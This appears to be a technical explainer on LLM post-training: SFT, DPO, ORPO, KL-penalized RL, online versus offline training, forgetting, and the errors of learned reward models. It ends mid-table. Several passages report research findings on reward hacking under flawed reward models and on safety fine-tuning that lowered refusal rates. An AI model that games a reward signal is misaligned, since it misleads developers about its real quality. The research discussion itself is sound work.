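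Training on wrong answers alone can work too. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B attempt 7,500 MATH problems and trained it only by lowering the probability of its incorrect attempts. Its single-attempt accuracy came close to that of models trained with PPO and GRPO, and with 256 attempts per problem it solved more problems than they did. Training only on correct attempts raised single-attempt accuracy, but with more than eight attempts the model solved fewer problems than before training, because its answers had become less varied.

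Penalizing a token lowers its logit and raises the other tokens' logits in proportion to their current probabilities. If training penalizes "Sydney", the upward push on "Canberra" is 39 times as strong as the push on the paragraph, because "Canberra" was already 39 times as likely. Penalizing wrong answers therefore helps most when the right answer already has substantial probability.

Developers can also turn wrong answers into ordinary training text. Zhu, Wang and colleagues did this in *Continual SFT Matches Multimodal RLHF with Negative Supervision* with LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. A stronger model such as GPT-4 compared LLaVA's rejected descriptions with correct ones and wrote questions and answers about the mistakes. If LLaVA mistook a travel book for a recipe book, the stronger model would write a question about whether it was a recipe book, with the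 answer "No".

With 10,000 examples from one dataset, SFT on this text raised the combined score on comprehension benchmarks by 4.6 points. A version of DPO raised it by 3.0 points, and SFT on correct descriptions alone raised it by 0.4. The loss is unweighted likelihood. The preference comes from the stronger model, which is given the correct description when it writes the text.

### Matching a better distribution

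Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is also a form of distribution matching. For a single prompt, its objective is

E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = −β E[log (π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)))], for y drawn from π.

The expression π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. Let Z be its sum over all responses, and define the tilted distribution as

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

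Substituting Z π*(y) into the objective gives

E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

Z depends on the reference model, the scores and β, but not on π. The last KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so the tilted distribution π* is the only policy that maximizes the objective.

In the example, with β = 0.5, tilting multiplies the weight of "Canberra" by exp(1/0.5), or 7.39, and leaves the weights of the wrong answers unchanged. "Canberra" then has a weight of 2.88 and the other two answers have a combined weight of 0.61, so rescaling gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.83.

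| Policy | Accuracy | KL from the reference model, in nats | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 39% | 0 | 0.39 |
| Tilted distribution | 83% | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Always "Canberra" | 100% | 0.94 | 0.53 |

If Sydney were the capital, the same calculation would give the two Sydney answers a combined probability of 92%, so swapping the quality labels now changes the target, though it made no difference to likelihood training. Filtering is an extreme case of tilting in which responses that pass score zero and the rest score minus infinity.

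In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) treat the reference model as a prior and the exponentiated score as evidence that updates it. Training then approximates the updated distribution by minimizing reverse KL. Without the KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, even if the scores are perfect.

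Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They say that maximizing reward alone produces degenerate text, while methods that match a target distribution without reinforcement learning work well. How much the loss of variety matters depends on the task. A model can always answer "Canberra" when asked for Australia's capital, but a model that always told the same story would be of little use. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that there is a case for wanting only the best output in tasks such as translation, although a full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is.

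### Fitting preferences directly

The tilted distribution also makes it possible to train on preference data without a separate reward model. Taking logarithms of its definition and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

The best policy thus determines the scores, apart from log Z(x), which is impractical to compute because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used the fact that the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Log Z(x) is the same for both responses, so it cancels. Replacing π* with the policy in training and putting the difference into the reward-model loss gives direct preference optimization (DPO):

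DPO loss = −log σ(β log [π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β log [π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)]).

In the example, β times the log ratio for the tilted policy is 0.37 for "Canberra" and −0.63 for "Sydney". The difference is 1, which matches the difference in their quality. Like the reward-model loss, DPO's loss fits judges' verdicts about which response is better.

The DPO gradient raises log π(chosen) and lowers log π(rejected). Both changes are multiplied by a factor that shrinks toward zero as the policy learns to separate the two responses. Rafailov and colleagues also tried making both changes without this factor. When asked to summarize Reddit posts, the resulting model repeated the word "when" over and over. Without the factor, nothing stops training from driving the rejected response's probability toward zero, which is the problem that RIFT's linear penalty addresses.

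ORPO, the method that Hong and colleagues developed after seeing SFT raise the probability of rejected responses, adds a contrast to the SFT loss. Let P(y) be the geometric average of a response's token probabilities and odds(y) = P(y) / (1 − P(y)). Then

ORPO loss = SFT loss on the chosen response − λ log σ(log [odds(chosen) / odds(rejected)]),

where λ sets the strength of the contrast. If each answer were a single token, the contrast term for "Canberra" over "Sydney" would be 1.21 under the reference model and 0.04 under the tilted policy, before multiplying by λ. ORPO needs no reference model, but it also doesn't follow from the KL-penalized objective, so its target isn't the tilted distribution.

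Hong and colleagues trained Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of an older OpenAI model. Phi-2 won 71.8% of the comparisons after ORPO and 50.6% after SFT followed by DPO. The DPO baseline may have been weak, since the same recipe made Llama-2 7B produce output they couldn't evaluate.

### Why the chosen response can become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two responses change relative to each other, so it can fall while both become less likely. For example, a policy that gives "Canberra" 19.5% of the time, "Sydney" 4.1% and the polished paragraph 76.4% has a loss of 0.31 for preferring "Canberra" to "Sydney". That is exactly the same loss as the tilted policy's, which is right 83% of the time. Comparisons with the paragraph would distinguish the two policies, but no dataset can include every response a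 model might give.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this drop in the probability of chosen responses likelihood displacement. If each answer had its own independent logit, a DPO step would raise the chosen answer's logit and lower the rejected answer's, so the chosen answer would always become more likely. But in a real network, the answers share weights. The network turns the prompt into a hidden vector, and each token's logit is the dot product of this vector with the token's own vector. To favor the chosen token, training moves the hidden vector along the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. Tokens whose vectors point in that direction gain the most.

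Suppose the token vectors are single numbers on a scale from denial to agreement, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. To favor "No" over "Never", training has to increase the hidden value. A one-unit increase lowers the logit of "Never" by 2 and that of "No" by 1, and raises that of "Yes" by 1.

Razin and colleagues saw this in models trained on one prompt with one-word answers. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most. Displacement can also be harmless. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but the words that gained most were variants such as "yes".

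The consequences were more serious when Razin and colleagues used DPO to teach models to refuse unsafe requests. They had each model write two responses to each request and marked refusals as better. For over 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals, so the two responses in a training pair were often very similar. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

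Adding an SFT term for the chosen responses prevented the drop. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the least similar hidden vectors, after correcting for length, raised refusal rates even more. Razin and colleagues note that DPO often improves general instruction following, so displacement may usually be harmless there. It does more harm in math because only a few responses are correct, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO lowered performance on math and reasoning.

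This seems to conflict with evidence cited in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) suggesting that near misses teach a model more than random mistakes. But displacement depends on how similarly the network represents the responses internally. In Razin and colleagues' tests, similarity in wording didn't predict displacement, so a near miss can still be safe to train on if the network represents it differently from the correct solution.

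Displacement can also come from lowering the probability of responses that are already unlikely, which *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* calls the squeezing effect. When training lowers the log-probability of a token that already has almost no probability, the logits of the other tokens still rise in proportion to their probabilities. The most likely token gains the most, and less likely tokens lose probability, possibly including tokens in the chosen response. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) therefore pushes the rejected response's probability down less strongly when it is already low.

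*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that a few tokens whose probabilities fall sharply account for much of the displacement, and adds a regularization term to reduce it. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL penalty with other measures of divergence. It derives a condition that the measure must satisfy to prevent displacement, but doesn't prove that the condition is sufficient.

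### What likelihood training still cannot do

A likelihood loss can itself carry a preference if its weights depend on quality. Draw responses from the reference model, multiply the loss on each by exp(r(y)/β), and minimize

−E_ref[exp(r(y)/β) log π(y)].

Apart from the constant factor Z, this is the cross-entropy between the tilted distribution and the policy. It is therefore minimized by π*, the same policy that maximizes the KL-penalized objective. In the example, multiplying the loss on "Canberra" by 7.39 and leaving the other two losses unchanged raises the best policy's accuracy from 39% to 83%.

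A likelihood loss therefore fails to carry a preference only when it is unweighted and its target doesn't depend on quality. Suppose we swapped which of two responses is better, and the training examples, their frequencies, and any weights, comparisons or targets that distinguish responses to the same prompt all stayed the same. The loss would then be the same function of the policy, with the same gradient and minimum.

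## If preferences can be fitted directly, why does reinforcement learning often do better?

DPO fits a policy to judges' verdicts in one step. The older method first fits a reward model to the verdicts, then trains the policy on its own samples, using the reward model's scores. Swamy and colleagues cite comparisons of the two methods, from universities, companies and open-source developers, in which the older one did better. This is surprising because the extra step adds no information about people's preferences. The reward model is fitted to the verdicts, so it can't contain more information about preferences than they do (a result known as the data-processing inequality), and sampling from the policy adds no new verdicts.

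Offline training uses a fixed dataset, while online training uses samples from the current policy. It is puzzling that online training often does better only if its scorer was learned from the same dataset that offline training uses. A checker that tests each new answer supplies information that no dataset contained, so it is less surprising that fresh samples help when there is a checker.

### When both routes lead to the same policy

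Swamy and colleagues prove that, under idealized assumptions, direct fitting and reinforcement learning produce the same policy. The simplest version leaves out the reference model and adds the policy's entropy to the reward instead of subtracting a KL penalty. Any policy π gives each response y a score, log π(y), the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Direct fitting finds the policy π̂ whose scores make the recorded verdicts most probable.

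Now suppose the available reward models are exactly the functions log π for the available policies π. Fitting a reward model is then the same search over the same functions as fitting a policy directly, so the best-fitting reward model is log π̂, where π̂ is the directly fitted policy. The second stage maximizes average score plus entropy, which gives a policy proportional to exp(score). Since exp(log π̂(y)) = π̂(y), reinforcement learning returns the same policy as direct fitting.

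With a reference model, a similar argument shows that DPO has the same optimal policy as KL-penalized reinforcement learning, provided the policy network can represent that policy. Both versions of the argument require that reward models and policies can express the same functions and that training finds the exact optimum. Neither depends on how much preference data there is or which responses it covers.

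In the example about Australia's capital, DPO and the two-stage route both end at the tilted policy if the comparisons cover all three answers and reflect their true quality. If judges compared only "Canberra" with "Sydney", both routes have many solutions. DPO can end at the policy that mostly gives the polished paragraph. With β = 0.5, the two-stage route can end there too if the reward model scores the paragraph 2.5 above "Canberra". The theorem shows that both routes have the same set of solutions, but it doesn't determine which one a real network will reach.

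### Five explanations and their tests

To find out which assumption fails, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using Stiennon and colleagues' data. They compared offline and online training with the same DPO loss. Offline DPO trained on the human comparisons. For online DPO, they fitted a reward model to the same comparisons, sampled 25 summaries of each post from the policy, and paired the highest-scored with the lowest-scored. The settings and the number of training steps were the same, so only the pairs differed. With GPT-4o as the judge, online DPO's win rate was about 10 to 12 points higher. A round of online DPO also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without new human feedback.

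Perhaps reinforcement learning does better because feedback is more useful on responses that the policy is likely to give. Swamy and colleagues object that the feedback comes from a reward model trained on the old data, and that one could in principle use this model to compute the best policy without sampling. So fresh samples aren't logically necessary, but they may still be useful in practice because nobody can run that computation over every possible summary.

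Offline training may also do worse because it doesn't hold the policy close enough to the reference model. DPO's loss applies only to responses in the dataset, and Song and colleagues proved that DPO therefore needs data with broader coverage than online methods do. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes but doubt that it is the full explanation. In earlier experiments, adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO didn't fully close the gap, and SimPO, an offline method with no reference model, performs well. They also note that their own two methods used the same regularization. That control is weaker than it looks, because the same formula restrains a policy more effectively when it is applied to the policy's own responses.

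Swamy and colleagues found little evidence that fresh samples help by making the optimization easier. Extra pairs labeled by the reward model might have helped in the way that extra digits make a Sudoku quicker to solve, even when the original digits already determine the solution. But the win rate barely changed when the researchers added posts from the SFT dataset, which nearly tripled the online training set.

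The gain from online DPO doesn't require varied data. The human comparisons covered summaries from many different models, and reward models might also make better use of that variety than policies do. To test this, Swamy and colleagues built a narrower dataset in which the SFT model wrote both summaries and GPT-4o chose the winner. Online DPO still improved the policy that had gone through offline DPO.

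The last of the five explanations is that reward models generalize better to unfamiliar responses. Swamy and colleagues compared three scorers built on the same network: an ordinary reward model, a "local" one whose score is the policy's log-probability for the response, and the one implied by DPO, which uses the log ratio to the reference model. The ordinary reward model was the most accurate on held-out comparisons and DPO's was the least. The three ranked in the same order in best-of-n selection as n grew. But the held-out comparisons came from the same distribution as the training data, so better generalization to unfamiliar responses can't be the root cause of the ordinary reward model's advantage. Something else makes it easier to learn from the same data with the same network.

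### Judging may be easier than writing

The explanation that Swamy and colleagues favor is a generation-verification gap, meaning that it is easier to recognize a good response than to produce one. A reward model sees the finished summary. A policy has to choose each token with all the possible continuations in mind. In the version with entropy, the ideal logit for a token is, up to a constant,

log Σ exp(r(y)), with the sum running over every complete response y that begins with the text so far followed by that token.

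The rule behind r may be simple even when these sums are complicated. Computing scores from a policy takes only a logarithm, but finding a policy from scores requires solving a reinforcement learning problem. Because DPO and the local reward model use token log-probabilities as scores, they have to learn the policy directly, which is harder than learning r.

This matters only if networks need less data to learn simpler functions, even when they could represent complicated ones. Swamy and colleagues cite several lines of evidence that they do. In that case, the first stage finds a simple reward model, and the second considers only policies that are optimal for simple reward models, a much smaller set than all policies. Swamy and colleagues prove that direct fitting would give the same result if developers could restrict it to that set, but the only practical way they know to do that is to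 train in two stages.

*Learn from What We HAVE* (2025), a paper on learned verifiers, draws on a theoretical result by Setlur and colleagues. When expert solutions vary, a policy trained to imitate n of them can fall short of the best reward by an amount that shrinks only as 1/√n, while the shortfall with a learned verifier shrinks as 1/n. A hundred times as much data therefore reduces the shortfall by a factor of 10 with imitation and by a factor of 100 with a verifier.

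For summarization, Swamy and colleagues found that a reward model much smaller than the policy was about as good at best-of-n selection as one of equal size, and that a much larger one was no better. This suggests that judging summaries is relatively simple. They then removed the gap in difficulty between writing and judging in two ways. First, they asked for two-word summaries, which need almost no planning, and online DPO beat offline DPO by only about 1 point. Second, they replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a metric that measures how much of a human-written reference summary appears, in order, in the model's summary. Judging ROUGE-L well requires knowing the reference, and a model that knows the reference can copy it. Online DPO gave no improvement here. Another pass of offline DPO gave a small one, so the score hadn't reached its ceiling.

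The hypothesis predicts both results, but both have other possible explanations. Swamy and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.1, so the 25 two-word summaries may have included few distinct candidates to learn from. With ROUGE-L, the reward model may have been inaccurate, in which case training on its scores wouldn't help under any of the hypotheses.

A large online advantage would count against the hypothesis if it appeared on a task where judging is as hard as writing, or if it persisted after a local reward model had become as accurate as an ordinary one. The hypothesis also predicts that the advantage will disappear with unlimited preference data and grow on tasks that need longer planning. In the summarization experiments, the advantage stayed at 10 to 12 points as the amount of data varied. Swamy and colleagues conclude that eliminating it would probably take far more data than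 the dataset contains. That may be true, but it makes the prediction about unlimited data hard to test.

### Fresh samples and negative gradients

In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) look for the explanation in the training process. They classify methods by whether they sample from the current policy and whether they have a "negative gradient", which actively lowers the probability of some responses. PPO has both features. DPO has only the negative gradient, repeated filtering (as in SuperHF) has only the sampling, and SFT on preferred responses has neither. In experiments ranging from toy problems to full-scale preference datasets, methods with at least one of the features generally beat those with neither, and combining the two helped further.

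With unlimited data and computation, all these methods would find the same policy. Real training stops much earlier, so speed matters. Maximizing likelihood pushes the policy to cover all the good responses at once. Fresh samples and negative gradients make training behave more like minimizing reverse KL, which can quickly concentrate probability on some of the good responses.

Tajwar and colleagues find that the benefit of online training depends on how often the reference model already gives the best responses. Offline supervised training can be enough if it gives them often. When it rarely does, a dataset sampled from it contains few examples of them, but an online policy can shift toward them in steps, and each step makes better responses more likely to appear in the next batch of samples.

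The negative gradient can't explain the gap that Swamy and colleagues measured, because both offline and online DPO have one. Fresh samples might explain it. When all the responses in the narrower dataset came from the SFT model, online DPO starting from that model only roughly matched offline DPO. Swamy and colleagues find this unsurprising, since the reward model was just relabeling the same kind of samples. But if the whole advantage came from learning a simple judge first, online DPO should still have done better. The result suggests that part of the usual gap comes from a mismatch between the policy and the responses in its training data.

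Training doesn't have to be fully online to reduce this mismatch. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) cites several studies in which DPO performed much better when developers collected new pairs from the updated model after each round. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, notes that such updates expose ranking errors that fixed comparisons can hide. For example, if a policy had drifted to the polished paragraph, most of its samples would contain that paragraph, and training with an accurate scorer would make it less likely.

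### Forgetting

Online training also tends to preserve more of what a model could already do. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained models on one task and measured how much their average accuracy fell on others. For SFT they used correct responses from a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and for GRPO they used a right-or-wrong reward. The training tasks were following precise instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and an arithmetic game (Countdown). All figures are in percentage points, and a negative loss is a small improvement.

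| Model and new task | SFT: gain on new task | SFT: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain on new task | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

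SFT gained more on IFEval, so reinforcement learning doesn't always improve more on the new task. It was much more consistent in forgetting less than SFT. The KL penalty wasn't the main reason for this, since removing it made little difference except for Llama models on IFEval. GRPO's advantage estimate wasn't the main reason either, because a simpler algorithm without one had similarly low forgetting, though it usually learned less.

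The amount of forgetting depended on which version of the model produced the samples. SFT on correct responses from the initial model still caused severe forgetting, but SFT caused little or none when Chen and colleagues generated new responses at the start of each pass and trained only on the correct ones. This second procedure repeats ordinary filtered SFT on each pass.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) offers a reason. A task usually has many good policies, and online training tends to find one close to the starting model. Suppose again that Sydney were Australia's capital, so that two of the three answers are correct. If a developer keeps only the correct samples, the plain answer remains 60 times as common as the paragraph, and the new policy is 0.49 nats from the reference model. SFT on copies of the paragraph alone also produces a policy that is always right, but it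 is 4.61 nats away. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that filtering out wrong samples gives the closest of all perfectly accurate policies. They also prove that, under certain conditions, policy gradients with a right-or-wrong reward converge to the closest such policy the model can represent.

They also found that KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task's prompts, predicts forgetting. Across training methods, it explained 96% of the variance in forgetting on a small image-classification problem and 71% for language models. In the image problem, they could calculate exactly which accurate policy was closest to the starting model, and SFT on labels drawn from that policy forgot even less than reinforcement learning. Negative gradients made little difference to forgetting. Online training on correct answers alone behaved like GRPO, while the offline contrastive method SimPO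 behaved like SFT.

Chen and colleagues report that this relationship between KL divergence and forgetting doesn't always hold in their experiments. They also found that training on the initial model's own correct responses caused severe forgetting. This is hard to reconcile with the relationship, because Shenfeld and colleagues' proof implies that these responses come from the closest accurate policy. One possible reason is overfitting, since repeated training on a fixed sample can move a model well past the distribution the sample came from.

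### Generalization, and stronger SFT

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu and colleagues (2025) trained models on an arithmetic card game and a navigation task, then tested them on altered versions. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) summarizes the study as showing that SFT lowered performance on the altered versions by 8% to 80% and reinforcement learning raised it by 3% to 61%, and attributes the difference to the training objective, not the quality of the data. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) also found that reinforcement learning consistently beat SFT at translating legal texts, and cites a medical study in which reinforcement learning was 8 points more accurate on unfamiliar multiple-choice questions.

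Two studies from 2026 suggest that the SFT in many of these comparisons was weak. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, point out that Chu and colleagues trained without long written-out reasoning and that other studies stopped training early. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 math problems with long solutions whose answers a program had verified. Performance outside math first fell, then rose above its starting level. After eight passes, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, had risen from 44.1% to 63.3%. Repetition mattered more than variety. With the same amount of training, eight passes over about 2,500 examples gave 59.9%, while one pass over all 20,480 gave 46.8%.

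The data and the model mattered too. Training on lower-quality solutions from the NuminaMath collection reduced the GPQA score to 38.4%. Gan and colleagues used NuminaMath for their SFT baseline, so some of the advantage they report for GRPO and GFT over SFT may be due to the lower quality of those solutions. Weaker models copied the length of the long solutions without gaining much accuracy. The training also made the models more willing to comply with harmful requests.

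*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods by training Qwen2.5-7B on math problems and testing it on twelve general reasoning tasks. GRPO raised the average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one correct solution per problem roughly matched GRPO on math but scored lower on the general tasks. However, GRPO had learned from eight attempts per problem. When SFT was given the same number of correct attempts as GRPO, about 39,000, it scored nearly as well. When about 98,000 incorrect attempts were added to equal GRPO's total, SFT matched GRPO. The incorrect attempts may have helped because many of their intermediate steps were sound. SFT generalized better than GRPO when 90% of its data came from the GRPO-trained model and 10% from the larger Qwen3-14B.

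The experiment shows that much of the benefit of reinforcement learning is in the samples it produces, and that plain likelihood training can pass this benefit on. Developers may still need reinforcement learning, because most of the data in the best mixture came from a model that had already gone through it. Hou and colleagues think that the larger datasets help by including more rare solution methods. In their simplified theory, a model trained with reinforcement learning learns all the correct methods equally, while one trained with SFT learns the common ones and fails when a new problem requires a method that was too rare in its data.

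Some of the measured differences may also have little to do with reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, whose questions usually have ten options, the GRPO-trained model scored 45.7% and the model trained with SFT on Qwen3-14B's solutions scored 1.1%. Guessing would give about 10%, so the SFT model was probably writing answers that the grading program couldn't read.

Developers often run SFT first and reinforcement learning second, and Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) find in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* that combining the two is becoming more common. Whether the first stage helps the second is unsettled. Gan and colleagues found that GRPO worked better alone than after SFT. But the survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites work that traced some newer methods' apparent gains over the usual sequence to bugs in the training software. Once the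 bugs were fixed, the usual sequence did best.

### What the advantage depends on

The advantage of reinforcement learning depends heavily on the size of the starting model. *Aletheia* (2026) trained models to judge code and measured how well they picked the best of several programs. GRPO beat offline DPO by 23.27 points with 1.5 billion parameters and by 6.65 points with 14 billion. At the larger size, DPO matched a version of GRPO that generated its samples in batches, and used less than a quarter of the compute. At 7 and 14 billion parameters, online training also didn't noticeably change how well models trained on easy problems handled hard ones. A stronger model probably benefits less from fresh samples because it already gives good responses more often, which fits Tajwar and colleagues' account.

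These models were learning to judge, so a gap between judging and writing can't easily explain why GRPO still did better. That explanation is most plausible when outputs are long but easy to assess, and the best evidence for it comes from one summarization dataset and models with at most 6.9 billion parameters. Evidence from more tasks and model families supports the benefit of training on a model's own samples, particularly for reducing forgetting. But repeated filtering also provides much of that benefit, so the evidence is a stronger reason to keep collecting new samples than to prefer reinforcement learning to a likelihood loss.

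Online training with a learned reward model also depends on that model staying accurate as the policy changes. The summarization policies improved because their reward model ranked new summaries better than the policies' own log-probabilities did. But in the Australia example, the flawed reward model would give the polished paragraph the highest score each time the policy produced it, so training would make that paragraph more common.

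## What do learned reward models get wrong?

Real reward models make mistakes like the one in the Australia example for several reasons. Judges contradict each other and may share a bias. A comparison shows which response is better but not how much better. Developers can collect only a limited number of comparisons, usually on a narrow range of responses. More data of the same kind helps with only some of these problems.

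### Noisy labels and shared biases

Stiennon and colleagues trained their labelers carefully and compared the labelers' judgments on pairs of summaries with their own. Labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The labelers were therefore about as reliable as the researchers who designed the task, and much of the disagreement came from its difficulty.

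Disagreement between researchers limits how well any reward model can score when tested against their verdicts. Suppose each researcher independently gives the right verdict with probability q. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability q² + (1 − q)². That equals 0.73 when q is about 0.84. Even a perfect reward model would then agree with a single researcher only about 84% of the time.

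Random mistakes by judges do little harm if there are enough comparisons. If judges flip a fraction ε of their verdicts at random, a response that should win a share p of its comparisons wins ε + (1 − 2ε)p of them. If ε is below one half, the new share is above 50% exactly when p is. The noise moves the scores closer together but keeps their order.

A bias that the judges share doesn't average out. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the paragraph's lead of 1 over "Canberra" means judges chose the paragraph 73% of the time. This would happen if 73% of judges picked the answer that looked more thorough without checking the fact, and the other 27% knew the capital. A million more comparisons from the same judges would only make the estimate of the lead more precise. The reward model's error comes from the judges, whose choices it predicts correctly.

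Stiennon and colleagues had seen this happen in the earlier project by Ziegler and colleagues. Labelers liked summaries that copied sentences from the original text and gave good ratings to summaries the researchers thought were fairly poor.

### Comparisons give order, not size

*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) proves that a model trained only on comparisons can end up far from the best it could be, even if the comparisons are unlimited and error-free, and include fresh responses collected during training. The paper treats a pretrained model as a collection of strategies, such as answering directly or checking each step and backtracking. Post-training decides which strategy the model uses for each question. The model can't tell all questions apart, so it has to use the same strategy for many of them.

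The following numbers are the quality of three strategies on three questions that the model can't tell apart. They are one instance of a general example from Zhao and colleagues.

| Strategy | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Specialized | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cautious | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

The cautious strategy is the best choice overall, although it doesn't come first on any question. If its quality drops from 0.9 to 0.1 on all three questions, its total falls to 0.3 and the direct strategy becomes the best choice. But the cautious strategy still comes second on every question, so every comparison has the same result. An algorithm that uses only comparisons can't distinguish the two cases, no matter how many comparisons it has, so whichever strategy it picks will be wrong in at least one of them. Earlier work showed that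 standard preference training amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count, which awards points by rank. The direct strategy gets 4 points, the cautious one 3 and the specialized one 2, so the rule chooses the direct strategy in both cases.

The general theorem covers every pretrained model and every algorithm that learns from comparisons alone. For each such pair, there is some measure of quality on which the best achievable model beats the trained one by a factor of at least order √m, where m is the number of strategies. This is a worst case, and typical goals may be much less affected. The theorem also assumes that the model cannot treat each question separately. If it could, knowing the best strategy for each question would be enough.

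Noise in the comparisons can help. In the Bradley–Terry model, a response with a larger lead wins more often, so if real judges followed the model exactly, enough noisy comparisons would reveal the size of the lead, which perfect comparisons cannot. Zhao and colleagues doubt that real judges follow it. In the Australia example, the 73% measures how many judges skipped the fact check, which has little to do with how bad the wrong answer is. Zhao and colleagues also prove that the problem remains under a version of the model in which the odds of winning equal the ratio of the two responses' qualities. Comparisons then reveal that ratio for each question, but not how much is at stake on one question relative to another.

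Zhao and colleagues think this matters most for reasoning. For each of 50 math and reasoning questions, they paired a correct answer that included backtracking with a correct answer that didn't. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human annotator, chose the answer without backtracking in a large majority of pairs. That choice is sensible when both answers are correct, since the direct one is easier to read. But a model trained on such choices may also backtrack less on hard problems, where it needs to catch its mistakes. The experiment didn't test human annotators or a trained model, so it supports only the claim that annotators prefer answers without backtracking.

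Even a little information about how much better one response is than another can limit the shortfall. Zhao and colleagues cite a result from voting theory that the shortfall stays within a constant factor if the number of numerical ratings is proportional to (log m)². Judges could supply this information by flagging especially poor responses or by saying how strongly they prefer one response to the other.

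### Few comparisons, from a narrow range of responses

Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling model size raised it by about 1.8. If the trend for data continued, gaining 10 points would take more than 500 times as many comparisons.

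Which responses the judges compare also matters. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* They avoided rater noise by using an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the measure of true quality and labeling all the pairs with it. They then trained five reward models, varying how many training pairs came from the policy they planned to improve, a version of Pythia-2.8B. The rest came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset.

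| Share of training pairs from the policy | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% |

The reward model trained only on public data was the most accurate on public data and the least accurate on the policy's responses, where guessing would score 50%. Razin and colleagues report that reward models with this pattern of accuracy were poor at training the policy and tended to cause reward hacking.

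### Length and style

Some errors follow a pattern that training can exploit, such as undervaluing improvements that make a summary shorter. To test their reward models, Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers to improve summaries with small edits. Their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% for a separate group of people. But when the edit made the summary shorter, the figures were 62.6% for the reward model and 76.4% for people. The model was still sensitive to some changes in content. It scored the original summary above a version with the participants' roles reversed 97.2% of the time.

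Length bias is hard to remove because length is often a sign of quality. A longer summary, for example, usually covers more of the post. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that the chosen responses in preference datasets tend to be longer than the rejected ones. It also cites a study of two corrections, one that balanced lengths in the data and one that separated length from the rest of the score. Both weakened the link between length and score, but they also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favored the longer response.

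Some newer reward models have the opposite bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five on solutions to GSM8K math problems, using rewrites at least two to three times as long as the originals. The table shows how often each model scored the correct solution above an incorrect one.

| Reward model | Correct solution is concise | Correct solution is verbose |
|---|---|---|
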